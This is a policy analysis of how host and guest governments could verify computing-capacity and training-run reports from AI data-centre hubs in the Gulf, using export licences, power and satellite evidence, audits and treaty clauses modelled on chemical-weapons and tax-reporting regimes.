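Suppose Saudi Arabia's draft hub law is in force and an Indian company operates an extended hub near Riyadh. The company's agreement requires it to report its computing capacity to Saudi Arabia but bars Saudi officials from the building. The company reports 60,000 H100s, or 5.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Saudi officials who doubt the figure can look for evidence outside the building.

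| Evidence | What it shows | Main causes of error | Who holds it | Can the zone's immunities block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export licences | Type and maximum number of chips for a named buyer | Late or cancelled deliveries, smuggling, licence-free sales | US Commerce Department, exporter | No, except for checks inside the zone |
| Electricity records | Power drawn by the whole site | On-site generators, idle chips, other equipment | Host's power company | Not if the meter is outside the zone |
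| Water records | Use of evaporative cooling | Some cooling systems use little water | Host's water company | Not if the meter is outside the zone |
| Satellite images | Buildings and outdoor cooling equipment | Unknown cooling capacity, empty halls | Anyone who buys them | No |
| Company filings | Spending and large contracts | Totals that combine many sites | The public | No |
| Logs and inspection | Who used which chips, when and for what | Missing or forged records | Operator and developer | Usually |

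### Chip export licences

An application for a US export licence must name the buyer and the end user, and state the type and number of chips. The US government therefore has a record of many clusters in countries where it is neither guest nor host. Licences for 60,000 H100s would support the Indian company's report, but licences for 120,000 would cast doubt on it.

A licence sets a maximum number of chips, however, and the buyer may receive fewer or receive them a year later. Licence files don't cover smuggled chips or chips from Chinese makers such as Huawei. Saudi and Indian officials have no right to see the files, because the Export Control Reform Act requires the Commerce Department to keep them confidential unless releasing them is in the national interest. They could instead ask the operator for its copies of the supplier's paperwork.

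### The November 2026 export rule in the Gulf

The US interim final rule of November 2026, RIN 0694-AK50, restores the licence requirement for chips sent to group D:4, which includes Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. It also controls how data centres anywhere in the world, including the Gulf, use the chips.

The first change makes little practical difference to Saudi buyers. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule applied the requirement worldwide from January 2025. But Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the Trump administration enforced it only for the older country groups and for companies with headquarters or a parent in China and similar countries. The November rule formally rescinds the worldwide requirement.

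Under the second change, anyone who ships or transfers chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another restricted place. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to investigate their customers, including whether anyone in those places owns any part of them, directly or indirectly. A careful Gulf operator will therefore have a file on its large customers and their owners. The file could be very useful to a compute regulator, but the operator holds it.

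The duty continues after delivery. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer must obtain a licence if the hub near Riyadh starts renting enough capacity to a Chinese company. Morrison Foerster notes that this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November 2026, to obtain one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people.

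According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also adds up the computing power that restricted customers receive across "linked data centers", meaning sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as one system. An operator therefore can't avoid the licence requirement by dividing a Chinese customer's work between linked sites in Riyadh and Jeddah.

None of this amounts to a general reporting duty. The rule's reporting condition covers sales to American-owned buyers in five countries, none of them in the Gulf. If the hub serves only French and Indian companies, its operator may never need to contact the bureau after the chips arrive.

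But host governments have a reason to keep their own records. Commerce says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

### Licence-free chips in the Emirates

Exports to the United Arab Emirates fall under different rules. A July rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), removed the country from group D:4 but kept the licence requirement for AI chips, with exceptions for approved recipients. The approved recipients are Emirati government agencies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI.

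The exception applies only if the final recipient and all end users have approval. G42 owns Stargate UAE and OpenAI uses it, so chips for the site can arrive without a licence application. If the Indian government bought chips for a zone in Abu Dhabi, its supplier would need a licence. If the government rented G42's chips instead, G42's supplier probably would not need one, because a cloud customer does not receive the hardware, so it is arguably not an end user.

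The November rule makes it less clear whether other Emirati buyers need a licence. In July, the bureau based the licence requirement for the most powerful chips on the worldwide requirement that it has since rescinded. A separate requirement for less powerful AI chips names the Emirates directly. Controlling the weaker chips but not the stronger ones would be strange, so a buyer without approval should assume that it still needs a licence.

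Licence-free sales leave less evidence. The bureau expected the July rule to reduce applications for all kinds of goods by about 50 a year. An exporter still files a customs declaration when chips leave the United States, but servers shipped directly from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi never pass through American customs. The US government may therefore know less about approved Emirati buyers' new clusters than it did in 2025.

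G42's and Core42's approvals expire on 6 April 2027 unless the two firms become American companies by then or the bureau renews the approvals. If G42 reincorporated in the United States, it would also fit the 2024 proposal's definition of a covered U.S. person, so a revived version of that proposal would cover its Emirati clusters.

### Conditions for Humain, G42 and validated data centres

A licence can require the buyer to send reports. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 NVIDIA GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, dates the announcement to 19 November 2025. The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and the Bureau of Industry and Security monitors compliance.

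The terms do not appear to be public. The two companies may have to report only where the chips are, or also who uses them and for what. The conditions presumably still apply to chips G42 bought under that approval, but chips it receives without a licence carry no licence conditions. An agreement between the American and Emirati governments could impose other conditions.

Even the number of chips is ambiguous, because NVIDIA also uses the name GB300 for a module that contains two of them. If the approval is for 35,000 chips, and each runs at about the B200's speed, their capacity is 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, below the US threshold of 10^20. If it is for 35,000 modules, each company can buy about 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP/s, above the threshold. An official comparing a report with a licence must check that both use the same unit.

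An export licence can require information about who uses the chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* allows case-by-case approval of some chip exports to China and Macau, including NVIDIA's H200. Buyers must screen people who use the chips remotely, and applicants must list remote users in certain countries. A similar condition for a Gulf buyer would reveal the buyer's customers as well as its hardware.

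In 2024, the United States also began a "validated end user" programme that let data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. To take part, an operator had to let the government review its security and customers, accept site visits and send reports. The AI Diffusion Rule added baseline security duties, some of which were not due to take effect until January 2026 (Hogan Lovells, 2025). The bureau never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now rescinded most of it. No Gulf data centre is publicly known to report under the programme, so it is mainly useful as a model for future conditions.

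### Electricity and water

At the New Carlisle site's ratio of power to computing capacity, a cluster of 60,000 H100s should draw about 94 megawatts, and a cluster of 120,000 about 188. The difference would be hard to hide from a power company. The Saudi Ministry of Communications and Information Technology's *With HRH the Crown Prince's Support, Saudi Arabia Advances Global AI Standing* (2026) put the whole kingdom's data-centre capacity at just over 440 megawatts in February 2026, so the extra 94 megawatts would equal more than a fifth of the national total.

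The host has the best access to this evidence. Saudi Arabia's power company can read a meter at a substation outside the hub, whatever immunities apply inside. The guest state would have to ask its own operator or the Saudi government for the readings.

A meter does not record electricity that the site generates itself. In 2025, the mayor of Memphis said that only 15 of the 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site were running. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an American campaign group, then published aerial thermal images showing 33 giving off heat. Officials in Riyadh could check a hub's gas deliveries to detect this kind of unmetered generation.

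Water records are less useful, because low water use doesn't show that a site is small. High use can confirm that a site is large, since a 180-megawatt site would use about 6,500 cubic metres a day if it got rid of all its heat by evaporating water. But a site that cools its water in a closed loop with outdoor fans uses very little, which makes that design attractive in a desert.

### Satellite images and company filings

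Anyone can buy satellite images of a zone without the consent of the host or the guest. Epoch AI uses such images to track the largest AI data centres. Its analysts find a site through news reports, company announcements and permits, then compare images from different dates to follow construction. AI chips produce so much heat that most cooling equipment stands outdoors, on the roof or beside the building. The analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so this gives a rough figure for power. The analysts then use that figure to estimate computing power, based on the type of chip if they know it, or on the typical efficiency of chips at that date if they don't.

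Estimates of a site's megawatts based on its cooling fans are uncertain because an image does not show how fast the fans turn or how much spare cooling the operator installed. Analysts can use permits to correct the estimate in the United States, where many are public, but Gulf governments publish far fewer. A hall may also stand empty for months after the cooling equipment is in place. Small sites are harder to find because an 8-megawatt data centre can look much like a warehouse.

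A listed company's filings disclose its spending and its largest contracts, which can show that it is buying far more hardware than it has reported. But they seldom show where the hardware is. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, NVIDIA attributed 18% of its revenue to Singapore because customers received their invoices there, although less than 2% of its sales by value were shipped there. Filings are even less helpful for a private company or a subsidiary of a sovereign wealth fund.

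### From megawatts to FLOP/s

Suppose an analyst counts the cooling units at the hub near Riyadh and estimates that the whole site can use 180 megawatts. The table allows for a true figure of half or twice that, a margin chosen for this example. It uses 1.57 kilowatts for each H100, as at New Carlisle, and about 2 kilowatts for each B200, including cooling and other equipment.

| | Low | Central | High |
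|---|---|---|---|
| Site power | 90 MW | 180 MW | 360 MW |
| Chips, if all are H100s | 57,000 | 115,000 | 229,000 |
| H100 capacity at 16-bit, FLOP/s | 5.7 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 2.3 × 10^20 |
| Chips, if all are B200s | 45,000 | 90,000 | 180,000 |
| B200 capacity at 16-bit, FLOP/s | 1.0 × 10^20 | 2.0 × 10^20 | 4.1 × 10^20 |

The highest capacity is about seven times the lowest. The reported 60,000 H100s fall just inside this range, so the images give Saudi officials a reason to ask questions without proving the report wrong.

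A meter reading narrows the range considerably. If the hub draws a steady 180 megawatts, licence files show only H100s, and each chip accounts for 1.57 kilowatts, the hub has about 115,000 chips. That is nearly twice the number in the report and puts the hub above the threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s. But cooling takes more electricity in Riyadh's summer. If each chip accounts for 1.9 kilowatts, the hub has about 95,000 chips and 9.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the threshold. Idle chips would make the estimate too low, because they draw less power.

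The officials could then be fairly confident that the report was incomplete, even though they could not say whether the hub had crossed the threshold. For a company that had reported 110,000 H100s, the same evidence would show no problem.

### What outside evidence says about training

If the hub draws 180 megawatts for 60 days, it uses about 259 gigawatt-hours, enough for about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The electricity bill, like a cloud provider's invoices, does not show whether the chips trained one model well above the US threshold of 10^26 FLOP, trained three models below it with 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, or answered customers' questions.

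More detailed power data could help distinguish training from serving a finished model. In a large synchronous training run, the chips all pause at once to exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls within seconds. When a site serves a finished model, its power use follows user demand over the day. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025) describes how the swings from training can endanger the electricity grid and how operators can smooth them by running extra calculations during pauses, limiting how quickly a chip's power use changes, or installing batteries. Smoothing the swings to protect the grid also removes much of the pattern an inspector would look for.

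Reinforcement learning makes the pattern harder to recognise, because generating a model's attempts at tasks uses the chips in almost the same way as serving customers. A developer could therefore do much of its training in a hub that looked like an ordinary AI service from outside.

The finished model leaves no visible trace either. A model with one trillion parameters at 16-bit precision takes up two terabytes, so it fits on a single disk or can be sent over a fast network link in minutes. Outside evidence is therefore much more useful for checking a report on a cluster than a report on a training run.

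### What logs and inspection would add

A cluster's scheduling software records which chips worked on which job and when. An inspector can first check whether these records account for all the computing time. Suppose the hub has 115,000 H100s, which provide about 166 million chip-hours in 60 days. If the logs account for only 90 million, the remaining 76 million are enough for about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The chips may have been idle or broken during those hours, and the inspector can check this against the power records.

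Complete logs can still be false, since an operator might describe a training run as customer service or list a large run as several small ones. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check a developer's account of a run. During training, the chips occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model's parameters. The developer keeps the training data, the code and copies of the model from different points in the run. An inspector later picks a few stretches of the run at random, repeats the training from one saved copy to the next, and compares the result with the record.

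The inspector needs to repeat only a small part of the run. If a developer has falsified 5% of the stretches, checking 60 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one falsified stretch. In a record of 10,000 stretches, those 60 are 0.6% of the run. Even when a stretch was reported honestly, repeating it may give a slightly different result because of rounding, so the inspector also needs a rule for how large a difference to accept.

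This method tests the runs a developer declares. To find an undeclared run, an inspector must know about every chip and account for how its time was used. Licences and power records can help with this. Repeating part of a run also requires access to the model and its training data, which are among the developer's most valuable secrets. The inspector would probably have to do the work on a trusted machine inside the hub and take out only the result.

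Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find that states could eventually check large-scale AI work through six approaches. One uses security features built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example by protecting whistleblowers. Because the approaches are largely independent, a company would have to defeat several of them to hide a run. But Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

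Whistleblowers could help check a report without any new hardware. An engineer at the hub would know whether it held 60,000 chips or 115,000, and probably whether they were training a large model. Secrecy laws or a contract might stop the engineer from speaking to Saudi officials, but immunity for the premises would not. In a small team the employer could easily guess who had spoken, so few engineers would take the risk without legal protection from the country where they live.

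## Writing a reporting duty into a zone agreement

The agreement that creates a zone is the best place for a reporting duty, because the host and guest can use it to lift any immunity that would block a report and to cover every operator in the zone, whatever its nationality. Saudi Arabia's draft hub law requires a bilateral agreement for private and extended hubs. A virtual hub may have no treaty, so Saudi Arabia would have to make reporting a condition of approval. According to Pinsent Masons, the draft law is meant to promote technology for "peaceful purposes and uses", which gives Saudi negotiators a reason to ask what a zone contains.

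Drafters can learn from two systems already in use, one for chemical weapons and one for bank accounts.

### Foreign facilities under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to declare any they have. The duty to declare, in *Article III* on the website of the OPCW, which carries out the inspections, covers weapons a state "owns or possesses" and weapons "located in any place under its jurisdiction or control". The U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains why the drafters applied jurisdiction and control to places. Negotiators could not agree whether a state "controls" a chemical agent developed abroad by a company it partly owns. They could agree much more easily on when a state controls a place, such as an overseas military base.

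If one member keeps weapons at its base in another member's territory, both must declare them. The state that runs the base must give the location, quantities and inventory without exception. The host must report the same details. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (copy kept by the Federation of American Scientists) makes the host responsible for arranging this with the other state. A host that can't obtain the details must explain why.

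Inspections follow a similar pattern under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. When one state's facility is on another's territory, the state that owns the facility has the rights and duties of the inspected state, and the host must help the inspectors. Both states receive notice at the same time, and both can reject proposed inspectors in advance. If the facility belongs to a state outside the convention, the host must take "all necessary measures" to get the inspectors in and, if it fails, must show that it tried.

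A zone agreement could copy this division by giving the guest the full reporting duty and requiring the host to make sure the guest performs it. Neither government could then assume that the other was counting the chips.

The comparison fails in several ways. A zone often divides jurisdiction by subject, so in a virtual hub Saudi law would govern the chips and French law would govern a French customer's data. Jurisdiction over the place therefore doesn't determine who should report a training run there. The convention also requires a host to try to have another state's weapons removed within a year, whereas the host of a data zone has invited the chips and probably wants more. Finally, a training run can finish before an inspector arrives, while a stockpile stays in place until someone moves it.

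### Tax reports passed between governments

Under the Common Reporting Standard, banks report foreign residents' accounts to the local tax authority, which sends the information each year to the account holders' home countries. Before this system, a tax authority had to suspect someone and then ask for information (Parrinello 2026, *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency*).

The *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information*, as published by the Saudi tax authority (ZATCA), assigns the reporting duty by location. An American bank's Riyadh branch and its Saudi subsidiary both report in Saudi Arabia. A compute rule written this way would avoid the gap between branches and subsidiaries in the 2024 US proposal.

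The system has worked, but unevenly. Parrinello reports an estimate that it closed about 70% of Denmark's offshore tax gap. But tax havens still report about 40% less wealth than they are estimated to hold. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) finds that governments exchange the information well but are weaker at checking it. Of 118 jurisdictions, 97% had the necessary laws fully or substantially in place, but only 63% of the 108 reviewed in practice were "on track". Many had checked that banks were filing reports but had done little to check that the reports were complete and accurate.

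This system is hard to copy directly for compute. An operator that trains its own models would be reporting on itself, whereas a bank reports on its customers. A single account also attracts little attention among the many a bank reports at once, but a zone may contain only one cluster, which everyone can identify. Governments have nine months after the end of the year to exchange tax information. On the same schedule, a training run that began in early January could go unreported to the other state for almost 21 months.

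### Who reports

Operators are the natural choice for reporting hardware because they know what they have installed and there are few of them. But an operator may not know what its tenants are computing. The developer does know, and can add up the work done at other sites, but its only connection with either government may be the chips it rents. The agreement can get such a developer to report a large run by forbidding the operator to rent out chips for it until the developer has agreed to do so.

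Operators may try to pass the reporting duty to someone else. Parrinello describes leaked records from a large Isle of Man bank. The bank did not itself have to report 81% of the wealth that residents of participating countries held there, because the rules let the duty pass to funds, trust companies and similar firms, some of which the account holders controlled. An operator could likewise lease its chips to a small affiliate and call the affiliate the operator. To prevent this, the agreement should place the duty on the company that holds the right to run the zone and forbid that company to transfer it.

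The guest government could file the reports instead. This respects its authority, and a treaty binds it directly. It is the obvious choice for a private hub that the guest runs itself. For other hubs, this arrangement depends too much on the guest's laws and its interest in the subject. Norland, the invented state with no reporting law, could promise reports but have no way to get the figures. It would be better for the guest to guarantee that operators report than to write the reports for them.

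### Which government receives the report

The IRS's *FATCA information for governments* describes two reporting routes under the US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Under Model 1, a foreign bank reports its American customers to its own government, which forwards the information to the US tax authority. Under Model 2, the bank reports directly to the US authority with its government's permission.

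Under the equivalent of Model 1, the operator reports to the host, which informs the guest. The host can compare the report with the electricity meter and has the power to close the zone. But the host may also be a competitor. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns HUMAIN, for instance, and a foreign developer might fear that its plans would reach HUMAIN.

A rule that the operator reports first to the guest, which must inform the host, is easier to reconcile with the guest's authority over the zone. But the host then depends on the guest to pass the report on. A guest that sees the operator as a national champion might delay the report or leave things out.

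The operator could also send the same report to both governments on the same day. Neither government could then withhold it from the other, though the report could leak from two places and may lead to two sets of questions. This is probably the best arrangement for basic facts. More sensitive details can wait until one government has a reason to ask for them. Under Model 2, for example, the US authority receives totals for some older accounts whose holders withhold consent, and can then request specifics.

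### What the report contains

A company with secrets to protect would prefer to report only that it had crossed a threshold, but that would give officials nothing to check. Chemical weapons declarations are at the other extreme and include map coordinates, site diagrams and an inventory of each type of item.

A useful report on a cluster gives its address, the chips' owner, number and model, and any links to other sites. The number and model are more useful than a capacity figure alone because each government can calculate capacity at the numerical precision its own law uses. For a training run, the governments need the expected compute, dates and sites, followed by the actual figures when the run ends. They do not need the code, training data or model design.

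Planned runs will cause the most argument, because they reveal when a company may release a new product. But they are also the only part of the report that gives early warning of a model. If the duty covers only firm plans, developers may keep their plans vague. A developer might also plan a run of 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then extend it by a quarter, to 1.1 × 10^26. Developers should therefore have to give notice as soon as they expect a run to cross the threshold, even if it has already started.

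### When reports are due

The agreement should require operators to give advance notice of large runs and major expansions, as well as report a regular total. A cluster at the US capacity threshold can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days, so it could fit three such runs between quarterly reports. Operators would find quarterly reports alone easiest, since chip deliveries often slip and advance notices would need correcting, but corrections take little work.

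### Confidentiality

In the Federal Register, the US Bureau of Industry and Security called the information in its proposed reports "extremely sensitive" and asked the public how to collect and store it. A strict secrecy rule encourages companies to answer fully, but if it is too strict, the two governments can't compare what they have received.

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* deals with this problem by treating disclosure to the public differently from disclosure to other members. Members routinely receive each other's declarations, but the organisation may not publish them without consent. It may request only the minimum information it needs, and staff may see that information only if their work requires it. Plans and photographs needed only to inspect one facility can be kept locked up there. A zone agreement could likewise keep training logs locked up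 on site.

Under the convention, staff must also store information, where possible, in a form that does not identify the facility. That would achieve little in a zone with only one large cluster, because readers would know which cluster the information described. A zone agreement needs to name the only office in each government that may read the reports, and bar it from sharing them with any company, including a state-owned one. A government could still break this rule secretly, so the reports should be short.

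### Who may check

The host has the strongest practical case for doing the checking because it controls the land and can read the electricity meter. The guest can reply that foreign inspectors might steal secrets, and that it agreed to the zone to keep such inspectors out. But if only the guest is allowed to check, it may not closely inspect a company it wants to succeed.

An auditor acceptable to both governments is a reasonable compromise. The auditor could count chips and examine logs inside the zone, while the host continued to use evidence from outside. Either government could block the appointment by rejecting every candidate. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state may not remove an inspector from a team after receiving notice of an inspection, and repeated refusals go to the organisation's executive council. The two governments would have no such council, so they should approve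 a list of auditors before the zone opens and choose an outside body to fill any vacancy.

### False and missing reports

Under the tax agreement, a government that suspects an error tells the other government, which must use the measures its domestic law provides. If Norland were the guest, it might have no such measures. The zone agreement should therefore set out the consequences itself.

A fine alone may mean little to a company with billions of dollars of chips. Closing the zone would matter to the company, but it is far too severe for a clerical mistake, and a host that wanted to close the zone could use a minor error as a pretext. The host may also be reluctant to punish a large investor at all. Parrinello cites research in which information exchange increased the return of money from tax havens by up to 73% where havens enforced it strongly, and had no detectable effect where they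 enforced it weakly.

FATCA enforces its rules by withholding tax on certain US payments to banks that do not cooperate. A zone agreement could likewise restrict something operators need, such as chips. If an operator's report was still incomplete after a short period for corrections, the agreement could bar it from adding chips until the report was complete. This would be a heavy penalty for a growing company, but it would end as soon as the company complied. The agreement could reserve fines for deliberate falsehoods and closure for repeated ones.

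### Objections to a treaty duty

Companies will object that even a short report reveals commercial secrets. This is true of reports on planned training runs, and a leak could not be undone. Cluster size is harder to keep secret anyway, because chip suppliers, the power company and satellite analysts can already estimate it.

A guest government would agree to report to the host in the same treaty that gives it authority in the zone. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention similarly accepted declarations and inspections, even for military bases abroad. The guest may still object that reporting to the host defeats the purpose of having its own law in the zone. This objection is stronger for a government's own secret cluster, where the parties might settle for reporting the number of chips but not individual runs.

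The host may worry that operators will choose another country. The exchange of tax information between countries offers some reassurance, because Parrinello finds that offshore financial wealth did not fall after it began. But OECD's *Ensuring the effective implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) counts 127 jurisdictions that have joined or promised to, so customers had fewer places to move their money. Some still avoided the rules, and about 9% of the money that left tax havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British property, which the standard did not cover. A single Gulf host with a reporting duty could lose projects to a neighbour without one, at least before construction starts, so hosts would do better to adopt the same terms together.

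A threshold in a treaty may become outdated faster than governments can amend it. The OECD's *Multilateral Competent Authority Agreement on Automatic Exchange of Information*, which covers crypto-assets, refers to a separate reporting framework, and updates to that framework apply once each country enacts them. A zone agreement can likewise put its thresholds in an annex that officials can change without ratifying a new treaty. Those officials would have to resist pressure to add exemptions. In the OECD's tax reviews, the largest group of unresolved recommendations concerns exemptions that individual countries have created.

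### An illustrative clause

The following wording is the author's own and does not come from any existing agreement.

> 1. An operator with AI chips in the zone shall report if the chips its corporate group holds, inside and outside the zone, have a combined capacity above the level in the Annex. "Operator" includes the guest state. No immunity under this agreement excuses an operator from reporting.
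> 2. The operator shall report the address, owner, number and model of the chips in the zone. For chips elsewhere, it shall report only their combined capacity and whether a network links any of them to the zone.
> 3. The operator shall send the same report to both states within 30 days of crossing the level, every three months after that, and 30 days before any increase of more than one-fifth.
> 4. Before using the zone to train a model, a developer shall notify both states if it expects the model's total training compute, at all sites and stages, to exceed the level in the Annex. If its expectation changes during training, it shall notify them at once. It shall report the actual compute within 30 days of finishing or abandoning the work. Operators shall include this duty in their contracts.
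> 5. Each state shall use the reports only for public safety and national security, and shall not give them to any company.
> 6. An auditor approved by both states may count the chips and examine logs in the zone, but may not remove model parameters or training data.
> 7. An operator that does not correct a false or missing report within 14 days of notice from either state may not add chips until it does.
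> 8. The states shall review the Annex every year. Existing levels apply until they agree on new ones.
>
> *Annex:* The level for chips is 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, without sparsity. The level for training compute is 10^26 FLOP.

### Testing the clause on Larkfield

Larkfield, the hypothetical American company, has 80,000 H100s in Virginia and 80,000 in its Saudi hub. Its group total is 1.58 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so it must report, even though each site is below the threshold. Washington and Riyadh both learn that the hub has 80,000 H100s and that Larkfield has another 7.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s elsewhere, linked to the hub. The duty to report and the information both governments receive stay the same if Larkfield moves the hub's chips into a Saudi subsidiary.

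If Larkfield plans from the start to pre-train a model in Virginia with 7 × 10^25 FLOP and continue in Riyadh with another 6 × 10^25, it must also give notice before the first stage. If it decides to use the Riyadh hub after finishing in Virginia, it must give notice before the second stage, which is later but still before the model is complete.

The clause works less well if Larkfield lies about Virginia. If it claimed to have only 20,000 chips there, its total would appear to be 9.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s, just below the threshold, and it would file nothing. The auditor can count chips only in the zone, so Saudi Arabia would depend on the United States to discover the lie. A second threshold of 10^19 FLOP/s for the zone alone would at least ensure a report on the Saudi half.

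Rented chips are another gap. If Larkfield owned only 10,000 of the Virginian chips and rented the other 70,000 from an unrelated company, its group would hold 8.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s and would not have to file a capacity report. It would still have to give notice of a large training run that used the hub.

### When the agreement ends

Reporting should continue for as long as the zone's protections do. Reed Smith notes that under the Saudi draft, the protections could last up to 120 days after the agreement ends, or for a period the parties had set. Without a continuing duty to report, an operator could use that time for a large training run that neither government heard about.

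At the end of that period, the operator should file a final report saying where the chips are going, which runs are unfinished and who will hold the resulting models. If the chips stay in the building under ordinary Saudi law, the guest will stop receiving reports unless its own law still covers the company. Saudi Arabia will need a domestic reporting rule to keep receiving them.

Reports that governments already hold are easier to deal with. In the tax agreement, a government's withdrawal takes effect after about 12 months, and information it has already received stays confidential on the same terms. A zone agreement should copy this. A guest might prefer to have its reports destroyed, especially after a diplomatic break, but it could never confirm that the host had kept no copies.

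The operator's and developer's own records need a separate rule, because those records may leave the country with the customer's data. The agreement could require both companies to keep logs of large runs for five years and to deposit a sealed copy with the auditor, to be held outside both countries. Either government could then ask the auditor to check a past report, even if the two governments had broken off contact.
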